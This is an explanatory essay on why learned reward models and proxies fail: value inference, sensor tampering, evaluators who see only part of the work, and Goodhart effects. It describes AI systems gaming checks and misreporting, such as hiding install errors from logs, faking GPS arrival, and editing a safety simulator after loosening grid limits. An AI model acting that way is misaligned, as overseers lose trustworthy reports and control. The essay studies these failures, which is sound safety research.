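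*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the pessimistic view to discounting and proves that most behavioural models are not robust to a wrong discount factor. This is because adding a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty one step later leaves behaviour unchanged if the discount factor makes the two cancel. With the wrong discount factor, they leave a remainder that grows with the size of the bonus, and behaviour puts no limit on that size.

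The disagreement is partly about how much researchers know in advance. If they know everything about a reward function except the position of a landing pad, the function can't contain hidden bonuses, and a decent model of the pilot is enough to infer the position. Human values look much more like the case of knowing almost nothing about the function's form, where a small mistake in the model of the person can completely change the inferred reward function.

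### Means mistaken for ends

A model can also go wrong by missing the reason for a choice. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much damage this confusion can do in an environment with only three states:

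- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step.
- The instrumental state comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state has a large reward, M, and the agent then goes back to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, which earns −1 at every step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy spends an average of 15 out of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so its average reward per step is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12.

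Suppose a learner gets two of the rewards right but assigns the instrumental state 1.5 instead of −1, because people are usually pleased to get there. Under the learned rewards, moving on earns (1.5 + 20)/17, or about 1.26 per step, and staying earns 1.5. An agent that maximises the learned rewards will therefore stay forever and earn the worst possible true reward.

The severe-misalignment theorem generalises this within the three-state environment. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted mix of a state's true reward and its value (how much reward the state leads to). However small the weight on value, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example with M = 20, a weight of about 13% is enough. For a weight of 1%, the published proof uses M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300, although less extreme values would also work. Slightly confusing reward with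 value is therefore disastrous only when the prize is large and the agent can rarely collect it.

The confusion can also be large. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a promising state, but common learning methods assume that people add up only the rewards within each clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if each clip is a single step, both clips start in the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then a learner with unlimited data learns each state's value instead of its reward. In the example, the learner would rate the instrumental and terminal states 16.8 and 18.9 above the common state, respectively. The agent would get stuck even if M were as low as 1.1. With longer clips, the learner picks up a mixture of reward and value.

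Something similar happened in practice in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward favours the short successes, and a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the policy that earns the most reward may be to repeat the first exercise indefinitely.

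The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The danger is also much smaller unless the task has both large rewards that an agent cannot collect often and unrewarding but promising states where it can linger.

### What added assumptions and other evidence can fix

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they determine what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them.

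Two weak assumptions let us infer much of what the chess player wants from her moves. The first is that she cares only about the result of a game, which rules out the contented player. The second is that she chooses moves that serve her goal more often than she would by chance. If her moves are better for winning than random moves would be, she is not the contrary or the indifferent player either, so she wants to win. But these assumptions don't settle how much she values a draw. If she refuses a draw and then loses, she may care little for draws, or she may have thought her position was better than it was.

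Researchers can infer more from a person's behaviour when they know which mistakes the person makes. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Lawrence Chan and co-authors that inference can be more accurate with a demonstrator whose type of irrationality is known than with a perfect expert. They also cite Rohin Shah and co-authors, who tried to learn people's biases from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge. Assumptions about errors are therefore useful in familiar tasks where the errors are well studied, such as short-sightedness or misjudging gravity, but help much less when nobody has identified the errors.

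Evidence about how someone reasons can distinguish between goals that fit the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a hand that only one other hand can beat. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, her opponent, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the better hand, and be calling to flatter him with a big win. An observer could tell which goal she had by learning whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the observer could identify which parts of her thinking represented each.

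Asking Alice what she values is easier than inferring it from her behaviour. But her answer is also an action, and an Alice who acts against her own values would misreport them too. We can ignore this problem if we assume that people mostly mean what they say, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Questions and small experiments work best for distinguishing means from ends. For example, an assistant can offer the person who chose vegetables ice cream that is just as healthy, and see whether she still wants the vegetables. They work less well when the same mistake affects everything a person says and does. A gambler who is sure his luck is about to turn will place the bet and also say it is a good one.

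Dragan gives the example of someone who wants to be free of an addiction but, in the moment, approves of a system that feeds it. She thinks systems should stay uncertain about what people want, but warns that this uncertainty does not protect the systems from systematically biased feedback. Asking the person again at a calmer time would at least expose the conflict, but deciding which answer to trust still requires a normative assumption.

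The forum post *The AI is the model* suggests giving up the search for a separate utility function. Wanting to go to the gym makes sense only within a description of the world that includes a person, a gym and the idea of going there. A function that scored every possible history of the world in such terms would be too big to build, so a planning system would have to keep consulting its model of the person. This design may well be better, but the system would still have to work out which of the person's actions were mistakes.

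A system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour may have caused some of that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system could show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product and conclude that they really like it. That conclusion is correct if the buyers are rational, but if advertising can override their judgement, the purchases result from the manipulation. The sales figures are consistent with both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where she acts in ways that score poorly on her own reward function. To apply that test, the system would already need to know her reward function.

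## Sensors and the learned proxy

Even an assistant that knew exactly what a person valued would need sensors to find out whether the world matched those values. "Sensors" here means any source of evidence the system receives, including cameras, test marks, log files and the judgements of people who check its work. The third premise of the objection is that a proxy learned from this evidence misses part of the utility function. This can happen because the sensors don't detect something people care about, or because the trained model learns the wrong thing from what they do detect. More training can correct the second problem but not the first, because the evidence doesn't contain the missing information.

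### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose Maya wants her friend Tom to be happy, and her assistant can see his messages and photos. Tom might be happy, or he might be miserable and hide it so well that his messages and photos are the same. Maya would rate the first case 10 and the second 0. Any function of the messages and photos gets the same input in both cases, so it must give them the same score, however large the network that computes it.

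At best, such a function gives each set of readings the average true value of the worlds that could have produced it. If nine in ten people who send messages like Tom's are happy, the right score is 9. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses this conversion from the value of worlds to the value of readings to define misalignment as the average difference between an agent's utility for what it observes and the designer's utility for what is really going on. An average score may be good enough for an assistant that only watches, but it fails for one that can act. Suppose the assistant can either help Tom or coach him to sound cheerful, and both lead to the same messages. The two plans then get the same score, and if coaching makes the messages even slightly more cheerful, the assistant will coach him, with a regret of 10.

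Another sensor, such as a phone call from Tom's sister, might distinguish these two worlds, but other pairs of worlds would still produce the same readings. Scoring the assistant's beliefs about Tom seems better than scoring the readings. An assistant that understood people well would expect help and coaching to affect Tom differently even if his messages were the same, so its model of the world would include a difference missing from the readings.

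The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the remaining difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as friends, trees and cars, and they care about how those things really are, not just how they seem. Maya wants Tom to be happy, not just to believe that he is. An AI system has a different model, so before it can apply her values it has to find the part of its own model that corresponds to Tom's happiness. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in its announcement of *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty similarly, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

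Sometimes nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to what a person values. She may want the ghosts of her ancestors to be at peace, for example. A system that plans with her model inherits her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, her values may refer to nothing. People do cope with such discoveries. A mother in 1800 who wanted her son's humours kept in balance would probably have said, after learning some modern medicine, that she had wanted him to be healthy. A system could try to learn which revisions of this kind people endorse, but that inference needs the same kind of normative assumption as deciding which of their choices were mistakes.

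### Tampering with the sensor

A system that earns reward for its sensor readings may have a reason to interfere with them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination and stops driving. Under the paper's definition, an agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function when it changes how those inputs relate to the task by more than the designers intended. Taping a picture over a camera lens therefore counts as tampering, but turning the camera to look at something else does not.

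Their worked example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Two special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the agent's view. To get the highest reward, the agent fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. An agent that plans with the same view that determines its reward has some reason to keep that view accurate, because it needs the view to find its way around. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the agent no longer has this reason to keep the camera's view accurate.

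Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first makes the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that an agent earns nothing after visiting the square that makes fakes. In principle this always works if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, but a designer who could list the right actions would hardly need a reward function. The second, from Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs. In the grid, an agent that predicts its observations well has to keep track of the real diamonds, because the fakes can disappear and leave the real ones in view. This remedy runs into the pointers problem again, because the reward function must read those beliefs correctly.

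Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot work out which of its reward readings to distrust. In their example, a household robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot cannot tell whether that reading is false and the one for baking cakes is true, or whether baking corrupts the sensor and its owner really does want it in the shower. For every true reward function and pattern of corruption, there is an opposite reward function with a pattern of corruption that produces the same readings. Whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann reached the same limit for the chess player by reversing her goal and her planner together.

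The result assumes that corruption can take any form, but real engineers know more than that. They may have tested the robot in a laboratory where they are almost certain the sensor works. They can also give the robot evidence about the shower from other sources, such as stories or feedback on situations it is not in. The short circuit would then corrupt only one of several sources of evidence. Everitt and colleagues find that such richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors.

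A system's own knowledge might also expose tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts camera footage and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions fool the cameras. The prediction model may well represent this, because it helps to predict the footage. The designers could therefore train a "reporter", a component that uses the prediction model's internal state to answer questions about what is happening.

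The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem using the example of a diamond on a pedestal, filmed by a camera. One possible reporter outputs whether the diamond is really there, while another outputs what a person watching the footage would conclude. If the designers can train only on cases where the footage led them to the truth, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training but different answers when a thief deceives the camera. One proposed fix is to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's state, on the theory that a reporter that imitates a human viewer ignores most of that state. But the imitating reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the worlds that fit the footage to describe. These worst-case arguments show that the training signal doesn't rule out the wrong reporter,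 but they don't establish how often training would produce it.

### Evaluators who see part of the work

An evaluator is also a sensor, and often sees only a summary of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. An empty log may then mean either that the agent skipped the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

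An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a failure with the error on record −5, and a failure with the error hidden −6. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. An empty log could mean either no attempt or a hidden failure. The evaluator thinks these equally likely, so she rates an empty log at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

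| What the agent does | True average value | Average value the evaluator gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and logs errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 3.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements produces an agent that hides errors. In this example, logging errors would score better only if she were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew that the agent always hid its errors would read the empty log correctly, but evaluators rarely know an agent's policy that well.

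The opposite mistake can occur when another package installs successfully, because the log shows nothing by default. An evaluator who suspects that the agent skipped the job can end up training it to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden error deceptive inflation. Both terms apply whether or not the agent intends anything.

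They prove that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, and the policy that looks best to her differs from the policy that is best, then the policy that looks best shows at least one of these faults. Switching to it from the best policy raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, which can happen only if she overestimates the agent's results more or underestimates them less. The theorem also covers methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

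Designers could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see by modelling her beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works perfectly and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback can resolve. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the system hides errors, so the evaluator's feedback gives only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks them equally likely and rates the log at 10, both could be worth 10, or a success with errors hidden could be worth 20 and the other 0. A system that learned the values 20 and 0 would hide errors even if its model of the evaluator were correct.

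In four simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. They also prove that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the evaluator's values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Describing the beliefs at all is harder, since nobody forms an opinion about every detail of a computer's state. The 2025 paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* instead uses beliefs about the features that matter to the evaluator. A more direct approach would be to pay for a few evaluations made with full access to what happened and combine them with many cheaper ones.

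### Training on comparisons

Even if the sensors register everything that matters, a model still has to learn from a limited number of examples. Suppose teachers compare a tutoring system's explanations two at a time and a reward model r gives each explanation a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β set to 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual choice:

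loss = −ln P(the chosen explanation preferred to the other)

If the model scores explanation A at 2 and explanation B at 1, it predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability 0.73. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.

The training algorithm then changes the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the change is larger when the model had given the actual choice a lower probability. With a step size of 1, a choice of A would move the scores to 2.27 and 0.73 and raise the predicted probability of A to 0.82. A choice of B would move them to 1.27 and 1.73, and the predicted probability of B would then be 0.61.

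A real reward model computes all its scores from shared weights instead of storing a separate score for every explanation. Training on one comparison adjusts those weights, so it also changes the scores of explanations that no teacher has seen. This lets the model score new explanations, but the loss measures only how well it scores the pairs in the training data.

### Accuracy outside the training data

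Early experiments on small networks showed that a learned reward can fit its training data for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained to reproduce the true reward on an expert's behaviour. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data, but a map of the parts of the image that affected its output suggested it had learned a different rule. The learned reward changed sharply when the researchers altered the environment. It still produced a good policy when they added a second goal block, but when they added an object that destroyed the goal, it would have led the agent to that object, and the agent would have received no true reward.

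McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers usually train a policy and a reward model together and check only whether the policy does well. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They used a computer to generate preferences from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so human irrationality could not explain a failure. Poor sensors could not explain a failure in their main test either, because the true reward there was almost a weighted sum of quantities that the reward model received. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating errors in learning.

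That test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original policies ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen rewards ran worse. This is probably because a better runner produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. The effect did not clearly appear in their grid worlds.

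An experiment in a grid world with two rooms showed another cause. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the training data contained little about the outer one, and some reward models gave falsely high scores there. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the models tended to make different mistakes and averaging reduced their effect.

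McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs only the original policy can keep it and throw the reward model away. The failures matter when developers reuse a reward model, for example to train a more capable system. The experiments were also small, and nobody knows whether the same causes operate in larger models. McKinney and colleagues do cite a related finding from language models, in a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and co-authors. That paper's reward model became less accurate at predicting which of two answers people would choose as it rated the answers more highly, and highly rated answers are the ones an optimiser searches for.

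A more recent retraining test gave better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New policies trained on the repaired functions came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper recommends training for about as many steps as those policies did, which doesn't help developers who want to train for longer.

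Some benchmarks now test how well reward models judge AI agents' work on long tasks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the better of two attempts at the same request with the same tools, where attempts last between 2 and 64 turns. *OSReward* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer. Three people independently judge each run after reviewing every screenshot, thought and action, and a further review settles their disagreements. Checking the whole run catches an agent that reaches a convincing final screen by the wrong route. These benchmarks can reveal that a reward model misjudges runs already collected, but a high score would not guarantee that a new policy trained on that model would behave well, because the policy might produce runs unlike any in the benchmark.

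### Whether any capable agent must learn its objective

Beren Millidge wrote *AGI will have learnt reward models* as part of his work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He thinks critics compare learned objectives with an impossible alternative, a powerful agent with a fixed, perfectly defined goal built into it. Such an agent would need a function that could score any situation it might plan for, and he asks how anyone would write one, even for a goal as simple as making paperclips.

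If the function took the agent's observations as input, the designers would have to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looked like. The agent's score would also drop whenever it looked away from its paperclips, even to make more, and a new camera could break the function. If the function took the agent's internal picture of the world as input, the designers would have to understand that picture before the agent had formed it, and the function could stop working when the agent learned a better way to describe the world. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules define both the board and a win. Millidge admits that he cannot prove that every agent with a complex goal has to learn its objective.

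He also sees two advantages in a learned objective. Developers can correct it with more data, and because it would use the same kind of network as the rest of the agent, he expects it to generalize to new situations about as well as the agent's other abilities.

The first half of the argument is persuasive, and it weakens the case against learned proxies specifically, because a rival agent with a complex goal would also have an imperfect objective. But this does not make the objective good. An agent can pursue a distorted goal competently, and people need its goal to be close to theirs. The comparison with other abilities also leaves out a difference in feedback. An agent that misjudges the strength of a bridge will find out when the bridge collapses, but one that misjudges what its evaluators would want if they saw everything may keep getting good ratings. Millidge himself considers it an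 open question whether a learned objective could withstand a planner that searches for its mistakes.

### What a language model's grasp of values shows

Part of the pointers problem may be easier than it looks, because some concepts are more useful than others for predicting the world. Trees across the planet have much in common, so learning about one gives information about the rest. This pattern is useful for prediction, so any system that predicts the world well should have a concept of a tree that roughly matches ours. If happiness and honesty are patterns of this sort, a capable system will learn them without anyone having to define them.

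Language models provide some evidence for this hope. Millidge thought in 2022 that GPT-3, an early large language model, already had a decent grasp of common-sense morality, and by 2024 Dragan trusted Gemini to understand why a robot shouldn't knock over a house of cards. Much of the worry about learned proxies came from small networks that had to learn what mattered from a few thousand comparisons. A reward model built on a language model begins with a lot of knowledge about what people care about, so the comparisons may only have to pick out the right concept, not create it. This is a large improvement, and it makes the failures of 2020 and 2023 a poor guide to how well current reward models handle ordinary requests.

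But a system can represent people's values without those values governing what it does. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand what his victim cares about. A tutoring system might accurately predict that parents would object to leaked answers and leak them anyway because the marks improved, or use the prediction to keep the parents from finding out. Models can show the same gap with facts. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which found that the model sometimes gave information it knew to be incorrect. Because moral questions test a model's knowledge, researchers who want to find out what governs its behaviour have to watch what it does when its training rewards something else.

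Even if a reward model tends to learn natural concepts, it may learn the wrong one, because the wrong target may be just as natural as the right one. "The pupil understands" is a useful concept for predicting the world, but so is "the teacher thinks the pupil understands", and a good language model will have both. Training on the teacher's ordinary comparisons favours the second at least as much as the first, since she chooses according to what she thinks. To favour the first, designers need cases where the teacher is wrong and they know the truth. They can create such cases themselves, but only for deceptions they have thought of. For example, they can show a teacher the test results of a pupil who has memorised the answers, and train the reward model on what the pupil really knows.

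## Optimising an imperfect proxy

A reward model that has learned "the teacher thinks the pupil understands" may do little harm if a school uses it only to grade ordinary lessons. The fourth premise of the objection is that hard optimisation, such as searching for the lesson with the highest grade, finds the places where the proxy is wrong. To test this, we can take one imperfect proxy as given and ignore how many steps produced it.

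### Why search favours overrated options

According to Goodhart's law, once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying pattern in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities.

Part of the law is simple arithmetic. Write the proxy's score for an option as its true value plus an error:

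P(x) = U(x) + e(x)

The option with the highest score is usually both good and overrated. Suppose the true values of lesson plans and the errors in their scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system draws ten plans, the one with the highest score will score 2.2 on average and have an average true value of 1.1. If it draws 10,000, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Drawing more plans widens the gap between the score and the true value, but it also produces a better plan on average.

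Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both means are 0, the average true value of options that score p is

p × Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(e)],

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, an option that scores 4 is worth 1 on average. This average always rises with the score, so errors of this kind make a proxy disappointing but never make further search harmful.

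David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, and they distinguish three others. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, longer explanations may be better up to a page or two, but a 300-page explanation is useless. In causal Goodhart, the two are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Pupils who attend more may understand more, but paying them to sit in the room might improve only attendance. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as when a publisher writes textbooks to suit the scoring system. In all three, more search can make the outcome worse.

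### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy's error is often systematic. The proxy omits something people care about because nobody can measure it, so the same thing is missing from every score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case by treating a state of the world as a list of attributes. True utility rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with only some of them and ignores the rest. Each attribute has a minimum, and increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources.

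Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. For the proof, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free some resources, and spending them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score, so the search could not have finished.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure revenue and quality, and they use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and the minimum of each attribute is 0. The search might then pass through these states:

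| State | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first six points of proxy score raise true utility by 4, and the next four lower it by almost 6. Designers who checked the system only partway through would conclude that the proxy was working.

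The attributes a proxy omits can fall to their minimum without disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition, which they call compactness, that guarantees one. Roughly, compactness means that for any chosen level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that when compactness holds, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

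Neth thinks compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two non-negative features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy measures only happiness. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

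Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm. It holds both for a world that starts with 3 of each feature, where utility falls from 6 to 4.25, and for one that starts with 2 of each, where utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below 0. The theorem implies only that there would be harm if that minimum were low enough.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a floor. If utility can't fall below −100, every feasible state has at least that utility, including states that lie arbitrarily far away in some direction. But a floor does not prevent the failure, as Neth shows with an S-shaped curve that squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness no longer holds, but maximising happiness still leads to the same poor state.

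He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy never leads to the best state, because it pushes every omitted feature to its minimum. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds whatever state the world starts in. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each feature, but not if it starts with 2 of each.

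Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the regret, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Discovering the true utility function is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than that. The actual proxy loss is the fall in utility from the starting point. It is 1.75 for a start with 3 of each feature and −0.25 for a start with 2 of each, where a negative loss is a gain. Someone deciding whether to use a proxy needs the actual loss, since the true utility function is rarely available.

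Actual Balance is a plausible condition for many institutions. In one of Neth's examples, a university department maximises its number of publications. It could probably do better overall by giving up a little significance per paper, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all of it. Neth also keeps the original model's assumption that every feature competes for the same resources, which is less plausible. If pupils who sleep well get better marks, a system that maximises marks gains nothing by cutting their sleep, even though sleep is not in its proxy. The results also describe only where the search ends, and not, as Neth points out, how long it takes to get there.

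### Bad proxies that pass a test

Designers usually test a proxy before they rely on it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how strict a test must be to exclude every disastrous proxy. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, |X|. People and the AI system each rate every state from 0 to 1. The system passes the test if its rating differs from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. It then optimises the world, and as its power grows, the probability that the world ends up in the state it rates highest approaches 1. Cross and colleagues call the system's ratings catastrophic if this optimisation always pushes the average human rating down to the lowest rating people give any state.

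The theorem applies when people rate no state as perfect and do not rate every state the same. A catastrophic set of ratings can then pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, because one wrong rating is enough if it gives the worst state the top score. Ruling this out requires a smaller β, which means the system has to agree with people about every state.

The example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

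| Switches | Human rating | System's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people on three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows 25% disagreement. If all four states start out equally likely, one of the optimisers in the paper picks among them by the Boltzmann formula, with the system's power, k, in place of β. When k is 0, the average human rating is 0.5. At k = 10, the probability of a crash is 70% and the average rating falls to 0.26. At k = 50, the probability of a crash rises to over 99%.

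Requiring 100% agreement might be practical for two switches, but 20 switches have more than a million settings. The test can be a little looser if people rate some states as perfect, because a catastrophic system must also underrate all of those. If people gave 1.0 to the state where both trains go straight, a catastrophic system would have to be wrong about two of the four states.

When states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out catastrophic ratings. Here the system passes if its ratings of randomly sampled states are rarely wrong by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that for any tolerance and any failure rate above zero, some catastrophic set of ratings passes. They start from the human ratings and add a thin spike at the worst state, so that the system rates it highest. However many samples the testers plan to take, the spike can be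 made thin enough that they are likely to miss it. A test that limited the error at every state, not just at most of them, could exclude such spikes.

In a third model, the system's ratings depend on all the attributes people care about and rise with each one, but the system may trade the attributes off differently than people would. Its objective can therefore include everything and still go badly wrong. In the example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. It never wastes resources, so it ends up in a state where neither attribute can rise unless the other falls. But it may prefer any such state, including the one where it serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them.

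These theorems show that bad proxies can pass a test, not that training tends to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the spike as unnatural and saying they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to match human values well. To estimate the danger, we would need the probability that training produces each proxy, which their models do not include. In the railway example, training would have to produce a proxy that ranks the three harmless settings correctly but gives the crash the top score, which would be a strange mistake to make by accident. An optimiser also has to find the spike. If the spike covers a millionth of the possible states, a system that tries 1,000 states at random has about a 0.1% chance of landing on it.

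### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the stronger claim that almost any practical objective that scores outcomes rather than actions becomes catastrophic if the agent is capable enough. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is useless but safe, like an untrained robot that just falls over. An agent that knows its environment perfectly and pursues an objective unrelated to human values will reshape the world into something people do not want. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold set between these two.

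The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's values, in bits, that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / a

Here *a* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. *D* measures the distance between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an unrelated objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and pursuing the unrelated objective achieves about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

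According to the paper, the real figure is probably far larger. For an AI system that maintains software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. Most outcomes would turn out to be impossible, so the designers would need to list millions or billions of safe ones.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad would then give an agent no information about a blackout in Bradford. Reward models are useful because they generalise between such cases, so the assumption is very unfavourable to them. A second theorem groups outcomes and gives every outcome in a group the same value. The paper argues that this hardly lowers the requirement, but the argument assumes that outcomes in the same group are possible in exactly the same environments. That seems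 wrong for a broad group such as "the power stays on", which an agent could achieve in almost any environment, even if each sequence of logs is possible in very few. The theorem is better evidence that an objective has to generalise well than that no objective can do so.

The paper's example of a failure is more persuasive than its estimate. A system runs the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Engineers could rule out either trick once they had thought of it, but they cannot list every trick in advance.

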